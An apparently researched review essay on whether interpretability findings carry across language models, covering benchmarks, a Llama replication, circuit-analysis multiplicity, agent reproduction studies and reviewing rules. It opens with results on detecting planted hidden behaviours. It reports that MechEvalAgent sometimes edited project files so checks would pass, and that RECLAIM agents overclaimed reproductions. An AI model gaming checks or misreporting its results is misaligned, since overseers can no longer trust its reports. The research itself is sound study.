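With oracles and steering, the models that learned the behaviour during preference training ranked at or near the bottom for detection, for every behaviour and both base models. Detection was also harder in models that had learned by imitating a trained model's outputs. Oracles identified the behaviour in these models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this only for the cake beliefs, which were hard to detect in most versions.

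A benchmark could therefore cover several model families and still overrate a tool if its designers planted every behaviour the same way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend varying both the base model and the training method. They used two base models of about a billion parameters each, so their results can't show how far the rankings would differ among larger models.

### What a fixed list leaves untested

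MIB tests whether a method can find a faithful circuit in each model, not whether the circuits are alike. EAP-IG scores 0.04 or better on name completion in all four models, which would be possible even if GPT-2 and Llama solved the task in entirely different ways. Researchers could use the submitted circuits as a starting point for comparing the models, but they would first have to work out what each part of a circuit does. Comparison is also harder because circuits are sensitive to analytic choices.

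The lists also become outdated. MIB's newest models came out in 2024, and its largest has 8 billion parameters. Replacing them would prevent direct comparison with earlier submissions, while keeping them encourages researchers to use other models. *Slaying the Hydra* uses Qwen3 1.7B in its main experiments and reports MIB separately. *S^3martCirc* (2026) tests a new circuit-finding method on GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, but only GPT-2 is on MIB's list. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses MIB's scores and some of its prompts with four models of its own choosing, two of which are on the list. All three papers test several models, but the researchers are again choosing which ones.

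Developers can also tune their methods to models and measures they know in advance. MIB's private test set gives some protection because its name-completion prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data. But the private prompts run on the same four models, so developers can still tune a method to those models. A stronger test would hide a model as well as the prompts. That is difficult when submitters have to find the circuits themselves, because they need the model's weights. The organisers would have to run each submitted method on the hidden model and pay for the computing.

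## Reproductions by other teams and by AI agents

Benchmarks like MIB compare methods but don't test whether published findings hold up. Other research teams have to do that, and they must get the original experiment running before they can try it on another model. A team at the University of Amsterdam did both for a finding about how models choose between a fact learned in training and a false statement in the prompt. Their study gives an idea of how much work such a check takes and how hard its result can be to interpret.

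### Recall against copying

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can recall the fact and answer "Apple", or copy from the prompt and answer "Google". The team built 10,000 of these prompts from CounterFact, a public collection of facts paired with plausible false alternatives. GPT-2 small copied the false answer 96% of the time.

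To find out which attention heads decide the answer, they multiplied each head's output at the last token by the unembedding matrix. This gives the amount that the head adds directly to every token's logit. A head's score is the difference between two of these amounts:

$$\Delta_h=\text{logit}_h(\text{Google})-\text{logit}_h(\text{Apple})$$

A positive score favours copying and a negative score favours the fact. Two heads in GPT-2's last two layers accounted for about 70% of the negative contributions. Both attend to "Google" in the prompt and lower its logit, but do little to raise that of "Apple". They are copy-suppression heads, like those that lower the logit of the correct name in GPT-2's name-completion circuit.

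Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention from the last token to "Google" by five and left all other attention weights unchanged. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, boosting three heads in the same way raised the share from 30% to 50%. The original study therefore included its own cross-model check. Ortu and colleagues argued that agreement between two such different models made their finding stronger than most findings, which rested on GPT-2 alone.

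### A fault in the prompts

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on both models and confirmed the main claims. Attention contributes more to the outcome than the MLPs do, a few heads dominate, and the heads that favour the fact work by suppressing the copy. In GPT-2, boosting the two heads raised factual answers from 5% to 46%, close to the original result. However, neither team's Pythia results support one of Ortu and colleagues' claims, that early layers hold the fact at the subject's position ("iPhone" in the example).

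Dotsinski and colleagues also found a fault in the data. Ortu and colleagues said they had kept only facts that the model completes correctly without the "Redefine" sentence, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts and 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts met this condition. The condition matters because a model that doesn't know who developed the iPhone has no fact to recall, so its copying can't show how the two mechanisms compete. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the prompts and filtered them again for each model, which left 6,098 for GPT-2 and 10,697 for Pythia. The main results held when they reran the experiment on these prompts, which showed that the fault had not created them.

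The choice of subjects caused a more serious problem. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts are about vehicles or electronics, and nearly all of these ask which company makes a product. The product's name usually begins with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", so the prompt contains the answer. This probably explains why the fact seemed to be stored at the subject's position. Prompts about arts and entertainment, which tend to ask about a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, showed no strong signal at that position. Boosting the two heads made factual answers the majority in only three subject categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms.

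The wording of the prompt also changed the result. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words, and separately turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). These are the shares of factual answers in GPT-2, leaving out answers that were neither the fact nor the false alternative:

| Prompt | Before boosting | After boosting |
|---|---|---|
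| "Redefine" | 5% | 46% |
| "Review" | 2% | 31% |
| "Validate" | 6% | 50% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 50% | 94% |

Phrasing the prompt as a question raised the share about as much as altering the heads did, probably because the model could no longer just finish a repeated sentence. However, the 94% is misleading because it excludes the 1,403 of 4,329 question prompts that got some third answer after boosting. As a share of all the question prompts, factual answers rose only from 50% to 64%. This fits the claim that the two heads suppress copying and do not help recall.

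### From GPT-2 to Llama

TransformerLens already supported Llama 3.1 8B, so the team could run the same analysis on a third model family. Llama also usually copied the false answer, giving the factual one for 15% of its prompts. But only one head had a large score, and it favoured copying, while many heads each contributed a little to the factual answer. Switching off the copying head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only to 22%.

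The models start from different levels, so the last column below gives the rise as a share of the answers that were not factual to begin with. The Pythia figures come from Ortu and colleagues:

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads changed | Factual answers | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 2 | 5% to 46% | 43% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 30% to 50% | 29% |
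| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 or 2 | 15% to 22% | 8% |

Llama may spread this work over more heads, or the method may have picked the wrong heads. Size is an unlikely explanation, since Pythia 6.9B has the same number of heads and nearly as many parameters.

The method seems to work less well on Llama. Dotsinski and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the two answers through the layers. They saw almost nothing in Llama's first 15 layers, and about half of the final logits appeared in the last layer. The lens may have missed information in the earlier layers. The head scores have a related weakness, because they count only a head's direct contribution to the logits of the two answer tokens. A head that passes information to a later head or MLP can score near zero even if the answer depends on it. If Llama relies more on such indirect routes, the scores would point to unimportant heads, and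 boosting those would do little.

The interventions don't depend on the logit lens, so they do show that the three heads tested have only a modest effect on Llama's answers, but they don't measure the effect of the other 1,021. To find out whether Llama has a few decisive heads, researchers could patch each head in turn and measure how the answer changes. Dotsinski and colleagues leave the question open and suggest using circuit analysis or a tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer.

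The prompts also differ between the models because each model's set contains only facts that the model answers correctly. Llama's set of 13,120 prompts is more than twice the size of GPT-2's. Since the effect of boosting varied by subject within GPT-2, some of the gap may come from the mix of subjects. Comparing the models only on prompts that all of them passed would remove this difference with little extra work.

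The study shows that the published recipe for finding and boosting heads doesn't work well on Llama. This is useful to anyone who hoped to use the recipe to make models more factual, but it is only weak evidence that Llama lacks specialised heads.

### Many defensible analyses of one model

Dotsinski and colleagues describe the original choice of which heads to change, how many, and by how much as somewhat arbitrary. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices can change a conclusion when the model stays the same. Mahale searched for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small while varying seven settings, including the search method, how removed activations were replaced, the score for a circuit's performance, and the rule for its size. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run.

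Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour mainly happens and how many components it involves, in a form that a company could file under the EU's AI Act. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of combinations that lead to statement *c*, two combinations picked at random disagree with a probability of about:

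$$F\approx 1-\sum_c p_c^2$$

When classified only by location, 47.9% of the circuits were mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers, so *F* is 57%. *F* is 73% when the classification also includes the number of components. The two most common conclusions contradict each other. In one, many components produce the behaviour, mainly in early layers, and in the other, a few components produce it, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the edges found in either circuit.

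Part of this disagreement comes from comparing small circuits with large ones. Among circuits of equal size, the statement about location still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for randomly chosen edges. The search methods therefore detect some real structure, but much of the result depends on the settings. Using the same performance score reduced overall disagreement more than standardizing any other setting, but only from 73% to 59%. Drawing a different sample of prompts made almost no difference, so more data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

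These figures are not the probability that two real teams would disagree, because Mahale gave every combination equal weight, while researchers tend to use a few popular ones. Over half of the surviving circuits came from a single performance score, because the rule for circuit size rejected most circuits under the other three. The study also covers only one task in one small model.

Even so, it shows how a false difference between models could arise. Suppose one team reports that a circuit sits in GPT-2's early layers and another team finds it in Llama's late layers. The teams could have got both answers from GPT-2 alone by using different settings. Using identical settings on both models removes the most obvious problem, but a method can still work better on one model than on the other, as the Llama experiment showed. It would be better to run several settings on each model and check whether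 the results vary more between models than between settings.

### What the check cost

Dotsinski and colleagues report 57 hours of computing for their final results and 40.5 hours for tests and failed runs, on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying about $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the computing would cost:

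| | Hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final results | 57 | $156 | $201 |
| Tests and failed runs | 40.5 | $111 | $143 |
| Sum of the two | 97.5 | $267 | $344 |
| Total runtime in the energy estimate | 129 | $354 | $455 |

The paper does not explain the gap of about 31 hours between the two totals. The larger total comes from the computing cluster's statistics, which may include time the researchers didn't count. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that H100 rents had also risen by about 35% since January, so the same work would have cost less at the start of the year. On any of these figures, the experiments on three models and several sets of prompts cost a few hundred dollars. A cheaper processor might have done nearly as well, since most of the time went on ordinary computation outside the H100.

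The researchers' time almost certainly cost more. The original code was public but spread over several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed major changes to run. The team collected the code in one place, corrected errors that had changed results, and rewrote the plotting scripts in another programming language. They also had to find the fault in the data and rebuild the prompts. The paper doesn't report how many hours its five authors worked, but even one person's wages for a week would exceed the bill for the processor.

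In this case, the shared tools had already removed much of the technical work. Meta had published Llama's weights, and TransformerLens gave access to its attention heads. The tools did little to help with the remaining work, which was mostly repairing someone else's code. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs by themselves, could do some of these repairs.

### Agents that check interpretability research

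*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system for checking interpretability research that runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Given a project's code, data and report, it tests whether the code runs, whether the results support the conclusions, and whether a fresh attempt gives the same results. The agent that makes the fresh attempt can't see the report, so it can't copy the expected numbers. The system also tests whether the finding holds on new inputs and in a new model.

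They tried it on 30 projects, ten by human researchers and 20 by AI agents. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, often because of missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape. Some faults were more serious. In a project on how a model predicts acronyms, an agent reported a score of 0.66, but the repeat gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The conclusion of another project was that the results strongly supported a circuit, although the measured share of the model's performance that the circuit kept was −4.2%.

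Human judges using the same checklist spent an average of 2.2 hours per project, and often more than three hours on projects by human researchers. MechEvalAgent took about an hour on each of those and under half an hour on each of the others. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the judges found, plus 51 that they missed.

This comparison favours the agent somewhat. Bai and colleagues ran it three times on each project and counted a failure if the agent reported one in any run, while a single person checked each project once. The judges were also authors of the paper. But they rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, and some of the extra failures, such as the 20 examples, are easy to confirm by reading the code. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agent from running code, or showed it only the report, its agreement with the judges fell from above 80% to about 45%.

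MechEvalAgent was less convincing at testing a finding in a new model. It sometimes checked only a general property, such as whether early layers had a similar function, which the judges considered insufficient. In early runs it also occasionally edited a project's files so that a check would pass. Stricter instructions nearly stopped this, and the developers restricted its access to the files.

### Success rates across machine learning

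Larger tests cover machine learning in general. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major conference. For each paper, the agents had to reproduce one chosen result within a set margin of error and computing budget. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and weights, 27% when the weights were missing and 12% when there was no code. The best rate without code was 15%, by another agent, Muse Spark 1.2.

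Experiments on open-weight models are often in the easiest of these groups, but only if the researchers release their code. The weights are public, and many of the experiments need no training. Interpretability papers without code are in the group where even the best agent failed on 85% of papers.

The attempts were cheap. Salunkhe and colleagues put the cost at $12.21 per attempt and $66 per successful reproduction, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour. At $2.74 an hour, the figures would be about $16 and $85. The Amsterdam team's computing cost more, but that team repeated a whole series of experiments and added new ones, while each agent had to reproduce a single number.

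More computing would probably not have helped much, since the failed attempts used only 29% of their budgets on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents' reports were also unreliable. They claimed success 128 times, but an audit by another language model confirmed only 73 reproductions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, claimed only 19 when the audit confirmed 27.

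These rates probably understate what agents could do in late 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so they did not test the strongest models available. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but its result fell outside the allowed margin around the published number. Nobody repeated those experiments by hand, so the mismatch could be due to the agent, the hardware, chance or the original paper.

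Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, got much better results on a smaller scale. Their agent turns a paper's claims into a list of targets and can't finish until it has recorded evidence for each. It matched all 158 targets over 12 runs on four papers, according to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*. However, repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets, so this score isn't comparable with one where people fixed the targets in advance. The result still suggests that requiring evidence before an agent can stop prevents some of the failures in *RECLAIM*.

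The largest effort so far was a 19-day challenge that Hugging Face organised around the papers of another conference, ICML 2026. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and reproduced 266 papers in full. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested, although later review overturned some of the falsifications. Independent attempts reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A participant commenting on Hugging Face counted 405 claims that the same judging model had marked both verified and falsified.

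Such conflicts are a good reason to pay for several checks of each claim, which these prices make possible. Abid argues that people are still needed to work out which attempt was right, particularly when a result depends on a hidden assumption. Most of these attempts also tried to reproduce results in the original setting. An agent that reproduces a GPT-2 result has done the part that took the Amsterdam team the most repair work, but it hasn't yet tested whether the result holds in Llama.

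### The argument from automation

The objection that automated analysis could make it unnecessary for findings to generalise across models gets stronger as agents improve, and parts of the automation already work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that propose competing explanations for a feature inside a model and write prompts to test them, and other agents that look for new features. On Gemma 2 models, the tested explanations were better than those a language model wrote in a single attempt.

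Trott accepts that full automation might reduce the need to speculate about models that nobody has examined. He replies that researchers need a shared vocabulary, and that a theory of generalisation explains what makes two models similar or different. He considers such a theory a sign of progress in itself, whether or not it saves work. This argument should convince someone who wants to understand language models in general, but it is less persuasive for a company that only needs to check one model before release.

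The company, by contrast, needs an analysis it can trust. The circuits in Mahale's study came from automated methods and supported contradictory statements about a single model. Running such methods on every new model would produce a description of each, but nobody could tell which differences between the descriptions were real. Knowing what usually stays the same across models would help identify probable errors. For example, if 20 models have induction heads and an automated search finds none in the next one, the search is the first thing to check.

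The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that tools for looking inside models, such as activation oracles, have not clearly improved current agents' results, and that agents can instead study a model purely through its behaviour. If agents rely mostly on behavioural tests, automation may produce good predictions of what a model will do without explaining how the model does it.

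Even if the automation were perfect, outside researchers couldn't run it on a closed model, and a developer choosing between two training recipes couldn't run it on models that don't exist yet. Both would have to extrapolate from models that someone has already studied.

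## Surveys of published papers and reviewing rules

Extrapolating from models already studied is safer when those models are numerous and varied. Surveys of published papers give a rough idea of how many models researchers have studied and how varied they are. Reviewing rules also matter, because researchers have less reason to try a second model if reviewers don't expect it.

### More papers use several model families

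Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for research that used language models and found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The share of these papers that used models from only one family fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in the first half of 2026. The 2026 papers that used more than one family used about 3.5 families on average.

A paper can name a model without using it. Dunivin first searched the articles with a dictionary of model names that allowed for different spellings and version numbers. Some names, such as Gemini and Falcon, have other meanings, so a classifier (here a small language model trained to sort passages) checked whether each passage was about the language model. A second classifier judged whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it, and a third removed disclosures that a chatbot had helped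 with the paper. Most of the training labels came from a larger language model, which Dunivin had checked against 150 hand-labelled passages. The second classifier agreed with those labels 89% of the time.

A family counts as used if the classifier accepts even one passage, so each background mention raises the chance of counting a family by mistake. If the classifier wrongly accepts one background mention in five, and its mistakes are independent, a family that a paper mentions three times in passing has a 49% chance of being counted (1 − 0.8³). Papers probably mention more families in passing now than in 2023 because more families exist, so the real fall in single-family papers may be somewhat smaller than the measured fall.

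The count also misses some of the most carefully controlled cross-model checks and includes papers that don't compare models. Dunivin puts GPT-3 and GPT-5 mini in one family (OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss is a separate one). By the same logic, a study of eight Pythia sizes or ten random seeds would count as using one family. A team that studies Gemma's internals and has GPT write descriptions of the latents would count as using two, although it has looked inside only one model.

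Interpretability is a small part of this literature. Many of the papers use a model to classify texts or generate data. Dunivin treats single-family papers as a rough proxy for applied work and multi-family papers as a proxy for research on AI itself, so some of the fall could come from a change in the mix of papers rather than in how researchers work.

Even if the whole trend were real, it couldn't show what the interpretability tools contributed, because researchers also had many more good models to choose from in 2026 than in 2023. In 2026, 32.9% of multi-family papers used Google's Gemini and 24.4% used Anthropic's Claude, both up from earlier years. Outside researchers can't run TransformerLens or nnsight on either closed model, so these tools can't explain that part of the growth. The data also have no "before" period, since TransformerLens came out in 2022 and Pythia in early 2023.

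### The missing count for interpretability

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many models each interpretability paper tests. The closest surveys recorded other things.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 interpretability papers from a 2024 survey, and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40%, where random guessing scores 25%. More capable open-weight models were already available, so the team suggests that engineering difficulties were part of the reason. That is plausible, but the team was introducing a tool to remove those difficulties, and a small model is often a sensible choice for detailed work. Because the analysis recorded only the largest model in each paper, it also can't distinguish a paper that studied one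 small model from a paper that studied six.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and compared the strength of the wording with the strength of the evidence. Their records include each claim's text, location and method but have no field for the models tested. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) has a long table of papers, sorted by the part of the model studied and the methods used, but it also has no column for the models tested.

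Counting the models in a few hundred interpretability papers should not cost much. Joshi and colleagues estimate that they spent about $139 to have eight language models classify their claims, with the text of the paper included in every request, and counting models should be easier than judging the strength of a claim.

### Which models researchers choose

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is the closest thing to a census of models in this area, though it covers only research on syntax. It reviews 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers, with a cut-off of July 2025. The articles contain 3,074 separate results, of which 30% are for a single model, Google's BERT, and 58% are for BERT or one of its variants. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) account for 62%.

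BERT is a bidirectional model, which uses the words on both sides of a gap. GPT-2, like the models behind current chatbots, is causal and uses only the text so far. Of the studies in the review, 59% tested only bidirectional models, 28% tested only causal ones, and 13% compared the two. The difference between the two types could easily affect which mechanism a model uses. In "The keys on the cabinet are rusty", a bidirectional model can use "are" to identify "keys" as the subject, while a causal model has to identify the subject before it reaches the verb.

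BERT's 30% is a share of results, and one study can contribute many of them. A single study supplied 77% of the review's accuracy figures for agreement outside the main benchmark. The percentage also covers every year since BERT appeared, so it overstates BERT's place in current research, where causal models have dominated. The review is also broader than mechanistic interpretability. It classes 140 of the articles as mechanistic, and Graichen and colleagues complain that only 19% of studies use methods that intervene on the model.

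Their results do show how much the choice of model can affect behaviour. On BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, accuracy varied widely between models within each grammatical category. The models ranked similarly across categories, so most of this variation came from some models being better overall. One model is therefore a poor guide to how accurate models are in general, but it may be a better guide to which constructions are hard.

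Sharkey and colleagues complain more broadly that the overwhelming majority of mechanistic interpretability research is on transformers and so doesn't separate findings about particular models from general ones. They think the field may be missing evidence for or against universality. They use "model family" for a type of architecture, so a paper that tests Qwen, Llama and Gemma usually covers three families by Dunivin's count and one by theirs. Comparisons with other architectures are at least possible. They cite cases where methods developed on transformers, including those used for the GPT-2 name-completion circuit, also worked on some state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text.

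Dunivin gives these shares for open-weight families in the first half of 2026:

| Model family | Share of single-family papers | Share of multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

The most popular model families change quickly. Llama's share of multi-family papers has fallen from 58.7% in 2024, and Mistral's has fallen from a peak of 20.6%. A benchmark or hosting service that picked its models in 2024 would now lack many that researchers use.

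### Whether research follows the tools

Qwen appears in more than four times as many multi-family papers as Gemma, and in more than eleven times as many single-family papers. Yet Gemma has had public dictionaries for every layer of some models since July 2024, while Qwen got its first broad set only in May 2026. This suggests that language model researchers as a whole don't simply study whichever models have the best tools. Several people have worried that researchers do this, which would make agreement between studies less informative.

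However, this is a weak test for interpretability, because a team that only reads a model's answers has no use for a dictionary. Research that depends on dictionaries does seem to favor models that have them. For example, the MIB benchmark has no scores for SAE latents in Qwen, probably because no suitable dictionaries existed at the time.

The concentration on BERT is an older, similar case. Graichen and colleagues attribute it to BERT's early availability, strong baseline performance and suitability for many kinds of question. They add that researchers are now choosing a wider range of models, and for better reasons. An early lead can therefore last for years, although convenience was only one of BERT's advantages.

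Location also affects which models researchers use. In single-family papers, Dunivin estimates that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model, after adjusting for date and field. Chinese open-weight models account for the entire difference. The adjusted share of papers using one in 2026 was 37.1% for papers with a Chinese affiliation and 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. Other open-weight models were slightly less common in the first group (15.0%) than in the second (18.5%). If interpretability follows the same pattern, research groups in different countries may often be studying different models, which could explain some disagreements between their findings.

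A study's use of a tool isn't evidence that the researchers chose their models because of it. Dotsinski and colleagues ran all three of their models through TransformerLens, but they used GPT-2 and Pythia because the original study used them, and they don't say they added Llama because the library supported it. The release of Qwen-Scope in May 2026 allows a better test. If dictionaries attract research, papers on Qwen's internals should increase faster after that date than other papers on Qwen. Dunivin's data end in June 2026, which is too soon after the release to tell.

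### What adoption figures can show

Counts of citations and users do not measure how often researchers check interpretability findings across models. Citations include background mentions. In a sample of 1,500 passages that named a language model, Dunivin labeled 390 (26%) as mentions without use. A paper may likewise cite Pythia without using it.

Usage counts also don't show whether researchers tested a finding on more than one model. Dunivin counted 4,559 papers that used a Gemma model in the first half of 2026, about 10% of all papers that used a language model. We can't tell from this figure how many of the researchers examined Gemma's internals, used a Gemma Scope dictionary, or compared Gemma with another model family. Similarly, a researcher might use NDIF only to run one experiment on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. NDIF is designed for such experiments, and wide use of it could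 make studies of single large models more common. A citation of Pythia doesn't show whether a paper used one of its models or all of them.

A more useful figure would be the share of papers using a given tool that repeat the same experiment in at least two model families, compared with the share among similar papers that don't use the tool. Even then, a higher share among papers using the tool may not be the tool's effect, because researchers who already plan to test several models have a good reason to choose a library with uniform names.

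### What reviewers may ask for

ACL Rolling Review handles reviewing for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major outlet for research on language models. Its guidelines set no minimum number of models. Reviewers should check that authors explain why they picked their models and that the choice suits their claims. If the sample is appropriate, reviewers shouldn't object because they would have picked different models. The guidelines list claims about a population that the sample doesn't represent as a fault, such as treating results from language models of a certain size as results about language models in general.

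The guidelines also restrict requests for more experiments. A paper needs enough evidence for its own claims, and reviewers can suggest further experiments but not reject the paper for lacking them. A reviewer who thinks a claim depends on an extra comparison has to explain why in the review. Authors can report reviewers who ignore this rule. Similarly, reviewers should request comparisons with closed models only if they bear directly on the claim.

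Suppose a paper reports that two attention heads in GPT-2 small keep track of noun phrases. A reviewer who insists on an experiment with Llama is breaking the rules, unless the abstract concludes that language models in general keep track of noun phrases this way. In that case, the authors can either run the experiment or rewrite the abstract, and rewriting takes much less work. The rules may therefore do more in practice to narrow claims than to increase testing.

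Reviewers also score reproducibility, but the score covers only repeating the same experiment, not trying it on another model. The guidelines are more helpful to teams like Dotsinski's, because reproductions and reimplementations are eligible for publication and reviewers shouldn't mark them down for their type of contribution.

Written rules are only indirect evidence of what reviewers do. The organisers listed requests for extra experiments among common problems they had collected over past conferences, so reviewers evidently make such requests fairly often. Some authors may add a second model to be safe. The rules also cover only one group of conferences. Many interpretability papers go to general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and some influential work appears on company websites and forums without formal review.

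### Proposed checklists

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, propose a checklist that conferences could require authors to complete. Trott is among its authors, so it comes partly from someone who has argued at length that findings should generalise. It has three questions:

1. Do any of the main claims depend on the behaviour or internals of a pretrained model generalising?
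2. Is each of these models clearly identified, known to be stable, and available for others to check?
3. Do the authors provide enough information about the model to support the claim?

Authors who report only that a model did something once can answer "no" to the first question and skip the rest. For an open-weight model, the second question requires at least a link and a download date. What the third requires depends on the claim. A benchmark score may need only the model's text output, while a claim that some design choice caused a behaviour needs details of the design and often the training data.

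None of the questions is about how many models a paper tests. "Generalising" here includes even expecting the same model to behave the same way next month, which closed models often do not. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A paper on a single open-weight model could answer all three questions satisfactorily and still draw conclusions about language models in general, unless a reviewer read the third question strictly.

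The checklist is stricter in other ways. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are never sufficient for mechanistic interpretability and that open weights are only sometimes sufficient. They advise reviewers that unmitigated problems with closed models are valid grounds for rejection. The only conference policy they knew of on studying closed models was the ACL Rolling Review rule. If conferences adopted the checklist, it would mainly make cross-model checks easier for others, because every paper would identify a model they could download.

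Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist that comes closer to the issue. In its last item, they ask authors to state what their finding applies to "and not beyond", and give the example of English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, explicitly excluding larger models. Another item covers robustness to changes in prompts, random seeds and ablation methods.

Their audit also suggests that authors could use the help. In the main analysis, 53.5% of the claims used wording that could imply more about cause and effect than the method had established, for example by saying that a model "encodes" a concept when a probe had only detected it. The figure is uncertain, since seven language models that separately repeated the classification gave figures from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also warn against reading the result as a sign that the findings are wrong. The audit did not measure claims about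 how many models a finding covers. But a rule that ties the evidence to the claim depends on authors wording their claims precisely, and this audit gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Broader proposals for judging interpretability research put little emphasis on testing findings on a second model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out five dimensions for evaluating a finding, from causal validity to whether people can understand it. The closest to a second-model test is stability, which covers random seeds, checkpoints, settings and paraphrased inputs, but a researcher can vary all of these within one model family. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) uses three scientific standards: falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. None of the four kinds of method it rates meets all three, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. A method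 could in principle meet all of these standards on a single model.

### The case for and against requiring several models

The main argument for requiring several models is that one model can mislead. The head-boosting recipe that worked in GPT-2 did little in Llama, for example. A simple calculation shows how much protection extra models give. If a share *p* of all models has some mechanism, the chance that *k* models picked at random all have it is *p<sup>k</sup>*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the smallest share that is still compatible with finding the mechanism in every model tested:

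$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/k}$$

| Models tested, all with the mechanism | Smallest compatible share of models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |

Three models can share a mechanism that most models lack, so their agreement doesn't show that the mechanism is general. Testing a second model is much more useful for exposing a fluke. If only one model in ten has the mechanism, a second model picked at random will lack it 90% of the time. Both kinds of evidence are weaker in practice than these figures suggest, because real models share designs and training text and so are not independent draws. A rule requiring two or three models would therefore catch many flukes, but it wouldn't justify the phrase "language models" in a title.

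A fixed requirement to test findings in more than one model would reduce the depth of studies. Wang and colleagues designed new experiments for each group of heads in GPT-2, and a team with the same budget and two models would have had to stop much earlier in both. The requirement would also give researchers a reason to prefer findings that a script can measure in any model, such as how strongly a head attends to the previous token. Such findings are easy to compare across models partly because they contain so little information about any one of them. Teams would probably choose extra models that their software already supports, which would add to the concentration on a few model families.

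The burden on a small group would depend on the finding. Most universities could afford computing on the scale of the Amsterdam team's. For larger models, researchers without the US link that NDIF asks for may be able to use eDIF, a European counterpart that Michaelov and colleagues mention. A finding about a latent is harder to check in a second model if nobody has released a dictionary for that model. A strict rule would then favour large companies, or push small groups towards the few model families with dictionaries.

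Most people proposing standards don't set a fixed number of models to test. Joshi and colleagues write that their checklist isn't meant to raise barriers to publication, and that a narrow claim with clear limits is worth more than a broad one with too little evidence. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and stay open to revision, because the field is still working out what good practice is. They also describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in the same network, a conflict that a requirement to test more models wouldn't have prevented. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

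Teams can also divide the work. One team publishes a detailed study of one model and states its limits, and another tests the finding on other models. The ACL Rolling Review guidelines already allow this, but it depends on someone wanting to do the follow-up tests. Lan and colleagues note that many useful checks are in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where few people find them. They propose a shared platform for results too small for a paper, including failed replications, and acknowledge that it would be of little use unless people took part.

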